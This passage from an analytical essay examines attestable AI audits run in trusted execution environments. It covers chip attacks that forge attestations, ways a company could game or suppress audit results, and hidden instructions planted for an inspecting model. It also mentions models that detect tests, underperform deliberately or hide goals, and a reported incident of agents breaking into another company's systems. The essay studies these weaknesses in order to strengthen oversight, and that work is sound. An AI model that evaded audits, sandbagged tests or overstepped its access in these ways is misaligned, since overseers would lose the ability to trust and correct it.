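Some of the groundwork exists. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on confidential computing for their live services. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from its devices, already lets outsiders inspect the server software, and Schnabl and colleagues compare their scheme to it. These projects are mostly meant to keep prompts and weights private, so a provider would still have to add the model's hash and a link to a published audit.

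Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. But he adds that this readiness assumes the provider cooperates. A customer who wants an attested answer is worried that the provider won't.

### Who pays?

In a policy brief attached to their paper, Schnabl and colleagues argue that attestable audits could move costs from underfunded regulators to AI developers, who can better afford the hardware. Companies might also be more willing to enter regulated markets or volunteer for testing if their secrets were safe, and future laws might explicitly endorse the method.

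Google's participation gives some support to the second claim, though the model it offered was small, cheap and had been on the market for a year. The pilots give less support to the claim about costs. Computing is cheap compared with the legal agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues name as the main bottleneck, and that work falls on the evaluator as much as on the developer. AVERI, a non-profit, also took no payment for its evaluation and covered its own staff costs.

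A law can shift those costs more directly. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries starting in 2028. AVERI, which supported the bill, complains that such rules demand security and privacy in audits but offer little guidance on how to achieve them. Auditors also have a reason to please the developers who pay them, and Brundage has suggested letting companies fund their audits without choosing the auditors.

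## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

Even if the customer's software completes every check and finds nothing wrong, the signature could still come from a compromised chip. Even a genuine signature covers less than the customer might assume.

### Attacks on the chips

Schnabl and colleagues argue that isolation and full memory encryption stop an attacker with physical access from reading data in a running enclave. They say little about how the design would withstand side-channel attacks, which encryption doesn't prevent.

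Two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, get past the memory encryption on current server chips. The affected products include Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. An attacker needs physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that Intel's and AMD's security advisories treat this kind of tampering as out of scope.

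An attacker who read the memory would see the auditor's questions and the company's weights. On Intel's platforms, an attacker can also take the key that signs attestations, and could then sign a score of 500 out of 500 for an audit that never happened.

A more recent attack doesn't need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, studied AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They found that an attacker who controls the host machine's software and firmware can forge attestations, including ones that report fully updated firmware. AMD issued a security notice about the first of the two flaws involved, but said the second needed no action because an attacker would have to exploit the first one beforehand. A cautious customer could refuse all signatures from Milan chips.

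These attacks target Intel's and AMD's protections, not AWS Nitro, which the prototype used. That may only be because Nitro is harder to study, since anyone can buy an Intel or AMD server and take it apart.

Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that fixing the physical attacks would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and doesn't expect those changes soon. An older version of SGX for consumer machines resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

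The transparency log gives older results some protection, although Schnabl and colleagues don't make this argument. Someone who steals a signing key today can't insert a statement among last year's entries unnoticed. An audit therefore remains credible if it was logged before anyone could break the chip. That date is hard to establish, because the first person to break a chip may not disclose it.

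### Who holds the machine

Physical attacks matter much less if the machine is in a locked building owned by someone with no stake in the audit's outcome. But an ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software without showing where the machine is. A company could claim to use a well-known cloud while running the enclave on its own premises.

Rezabek and colleagues propose to close this gap by having the cloud provider add a second signature. Many servers contain a separate security chip that also records what software the machine started. The cloud provider certifies this chip, and the verifier checks that its record and the enclave's attestation describe the same machine. The cloud provider acts as a disinterested third party, which would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers.

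Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, has a simpler version. Each processor has a unique number, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate containing that number, and the verifier checks that it matches the processor's. This adds about 5 milliseconds to a check, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for obtaining a signed record from the separate security chip.

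Both schemes depend on the machine's owner having no stake in the result. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so proof that the machine was in a Google data centre would not have reassured an auditor worried about Google. The same problem arises when any developer runs audits in its own data centres. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the certifying organisation's machines.

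The problem is worst when the suspect is a government. Gloria Z wrote her analysis with international treaties in mind, for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. A state under inspection would hold the machines itself and might also have influence over a chip maker.

She considers hardware auditability the biggest obstacle. Anyone can read open-source software and rebuild it, but outsiders can't see how a chip was designed and made. Even if an inspector is let into the factory, everyone else has to trust the inspector.

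The origin of the keys is nearly as troubling. A few manufacturers create or certify the keys inside the chips, and whoever controls that process can produce a valid attestation of any software without having a chip. A manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, could therefore invent an audit score.

Gloria Z nevertheless thinks that most of the security problems are fixable. She points to open chip designs such as OpenTitan, some of which are already in commercial products, and suggests spreading trust across keys held by several parties. Rezabek and colleagues' design partly does this by adding a second signer. Sakurai's design spreads trust less, because it still relies on the manufacturer to report the right chip number.

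*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a lower standard, which is that hardware for treaties should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces for inspectors to find, as in nuclear inspections. This is sensible for attacks that involve opening a machine, but it would help less against forgery with a stolen key, which leaves no trace on the machine that supposedly ran the audit.

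### Using several vendors

Repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware protects the result at the expense of the secrets, and the size of the trade-off is easy to work out. Suppose each platform has a probability p of being broken, independently of the others. With n platforms, an attacker can forge every signature with probability pⁿ, but at least one platform leaks with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1:

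| Platforms | All broken: result can be forged | At least one broken: secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

The 0.1% figure applies only if the customer requires closely matching results from all three platforms. A customer who trusts only one platform still runs a 10% risk.

The platforms aren't independent either. According to Sakurai, the two attacks of 2025 share a root cause in how current TEEs encrypt memory. Suppose half of each platform's 10% risk comes from a weakness all three share. The chance that all three are broken is then about 5%, fifty times higher than in the table, while the chance of a leak falls only to 19%.

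A leak is also worse for the company than for the auditor, because the auditor can write new questions but the company can't make its weights secret again. The company therefore has a good reason to refuse a second platform.

### What the model's hash leaves out

The PREPARE statement shows that the quantised model 5e09 came from the full model a71c. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the copy as "a valid approximation" of an audit of the original, but their toxicity test was too small to establish that. A dishonest company might also search for weights that behave well only when quantised.

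The obvious remedy is to test the model that customers will use. The company could serve the quantised copy, which INFERENCE allows, or run the audit on a GPU with room for the full model. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that PREPARE could cover fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. That seems to go too far, because fine-tuning is meant to change how a model behaves. A signed record that one model was made from another is therefore no reason to expect the same score.

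The same weights can also behave differently with different settings. The prototype's toxicity test used the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and a fairly low temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. A company could sell the same model with other instructions and a higher temperature, and its hash would still be a71c. To rule this out, the inference software has to fix these settings or include them in the signed statement.

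Gloria Z thinks omissions of this kind are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since a company can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. She cites a review of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities.

Most commercial chatbots also have filters that block dangerous requests or answers. An audit of the model without these filters may make the product look more dangerous than it is, or the company may later remove a filter the auditor relied on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to the filter. The enclave starts with a public program containing the filter, then loads the developer's private agent (a model that can use tools such as web search). All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through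 that program, and the hardware signs a hash of the user's message and the reply.

Jin and colleagues name Attestable Audits as the closest earlier work and present their system as more flexible, because a developer can change the agent without repeating a full audit. But their system supports a weaker claim, that a filter ran, and they warn that this should not be advertised as proof of safety. In their test on ToxicChat, the filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A developer can also test messages against a copy of the filter until something gets through. A company could attest both the filter and an audited model, but nobody would know how safe the combination was until an auditor tested them together.

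A valid attestation leaves more unproved when an agent uses tools. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the agent called outside services, including the language model itself. The attested code shows which services the agent may call and how, but not what they will return later.

Model updates are manageable because a test that takes hours on a GPU can be part of each release. The auditor can reuse her questions, since they never leave the enclave in readable form. But she should limit how often she does this, because a company that gets a new score after every small change can keep the changes that raise the score and gradually fit the model to questions the company has never seen.

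Attestation also covers only the enclave a particular customer is using. As Gloria Z points out, the same machine can run a second protected virtual machine with a different model, with neither visible to the other. A company could therefore serve the audited model to customers who check the attestation and a different one to everyone else. Having the customer's app check by default would solve most of this. Treaty inspectors, however, need to account for every chip, and she knows of no settled design for that. She estimates that 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre could reach the strictest computing limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 100 days.

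### A test that customers can't read

The customer sees only the hash d3f2 and relies on the regulator to have read the test behind it. An auditor who wanted to please the company could write 500 easy questions, and the hardware would still sign the score. In a voluntary audit, there may be no regulator to read the test.

The company worries instead that the audit could leak its model. Its weights go into a sandbox with a program it can't read, so it needs a way to know that the number that comes out isn't part of those weights.

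Limiting the size of the result greatly reduces how much it can leak. A whole number from 0 to 500 carries at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits. Even the prototype's small 4-bit model has about 32 billion bits of weights, so copying them through the score would take more than three billion audits. Schnabl and colleagues specify "a single aggregated result" but set no maximum size, and a long written report could hide far more. Nine bits can still reveal something valuable, such as whether the company uses a certain design. A real implementation should fix the format of the result in the enclave's public software, where the company can check it.

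The company could still suppress a bad result. The enclave publishes its own score, so in principle nobody can withhold it. But the score has to cross a network that the company may control, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model. The published protocol doesn't encrypt the outgoing score, so a company could read it, block the message and say that the machine crashed. The auditor would know, because she has to send her questions again for every new attempt, but her contract may not let her tell anyone.

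Companies do restrict what outside investigators can examine and publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

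The protocol already contains most of what is needed to expose a missing result. Before any upload, the enclave publishes an attestation of its public key. If that attestation went into the log, and the final statement repeated the key, anyone could search for audits that began but never finished. The auditor could refuse to send her questions until the first entry appeared. Once the files arrived, a second entry could name the model and the test. Machines crash, so a regulator would still have to decide how many unfinished audits to tolerate.

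A valid attestation also doesn't prove that the secret test is good. A language model running inside the enclave could check this. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes a model that reads private files and answers an outsider's questions about them with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. The owner must commit to a hash of every file before the session starts, and so can't swap files partway through.

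Rowstron built this for private code in general, but it would suit a secret benchmark well. The company could ask whether the program outputs anything besides the number of refusals, and a customer could ask whether the questions are really about hacking.

The first results are mixed. Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published research papers. When he paired each set of code with the wrong paper, the system correctly reported in every case that the code didn't implement the paper. It was less consistent on questions of judgement. Three questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, had nothing to do with the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when he swapped the paper. The prototype also only simulated a TEE, and it sent the files to Google's Gemini model for analysis, which would expose any real secrets to Google.

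A dishonest owner can hide instructions to the inspecting model in the files. Rowstron accepts that this may produce a clean verdict, and relies on the signed record of what the model read to expose the owner later. If the model is public, the owner can test the instructions on a copy until they work, but if it is private, the other side has to trust whoever made it. Both sides could at least agree beforehand on the exact questions and the form of the answers.

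### What the score can show

Even a careful test, run on the right model and honestly reported, may not measure what people want to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, separate claims that a behavioural test can support from claims that it can't. Asking a model questions and grading its answers is a good way to test for an ability or measure bias. It can't establish that the model has no hidden goals or isn't deceptive, because a model that hides a goal during the test gives the same answers as a model without one.

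A result of 488 refusals out of 500 is decent evidence about how the model responds to requests similar to the auditor's, but very weak evidence that no phrase would make it comply with requests it otherwise refuses.

Keeping the questions secret stops the company from training on them, but language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Volkswagen's cars did this in emissions tests. They ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, so matching hashes would not have exposed the cheating.

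A valid attestation lets users verify that a model took a particular test and got a particular score. It doesn't show whether the test was well designed or whether the model deliberately underperformed. Schnabl and colleagues set out to secure the result of a test and leave its design to others, so criticizing them for these limits is mostly unfair. The criticism is partly deserved, though, because "Attestable Audits" lists deliberate underperformance among the problems that motivate the work and promises users a way to verify that they are dealing with a "compliant" model.

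Enclaves may also make better tests possible. Goyal and colleagues compared how much auditors gain from more questions, more computing power and more access to the model's internals. Questions and computing power mattered more than access for estimating bias. Seeing at least some of the model's internal activity was crucial for detecting lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access mattered most for catching a developer who reports a model's answer to a different question. An attestable audit already prevents that substitution because the model answers inside the enclave, but it does nothing about lies by the model.

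An enclave could let auditors examine a model's internal activity without exposing its weights. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a verifier would do this. To support a claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, for example, the company would supply a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request seeks such help. The company would also show which parts of the model produce the refusals, and that the pattern appeared during safety training. The verifier would repeat these analyses in the enclave and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

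They think the first two checks are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for those above about 400 billion. They also concede that a company could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. Asking for several kinds of evidence makes this harder, though nobody yet knows by how much.
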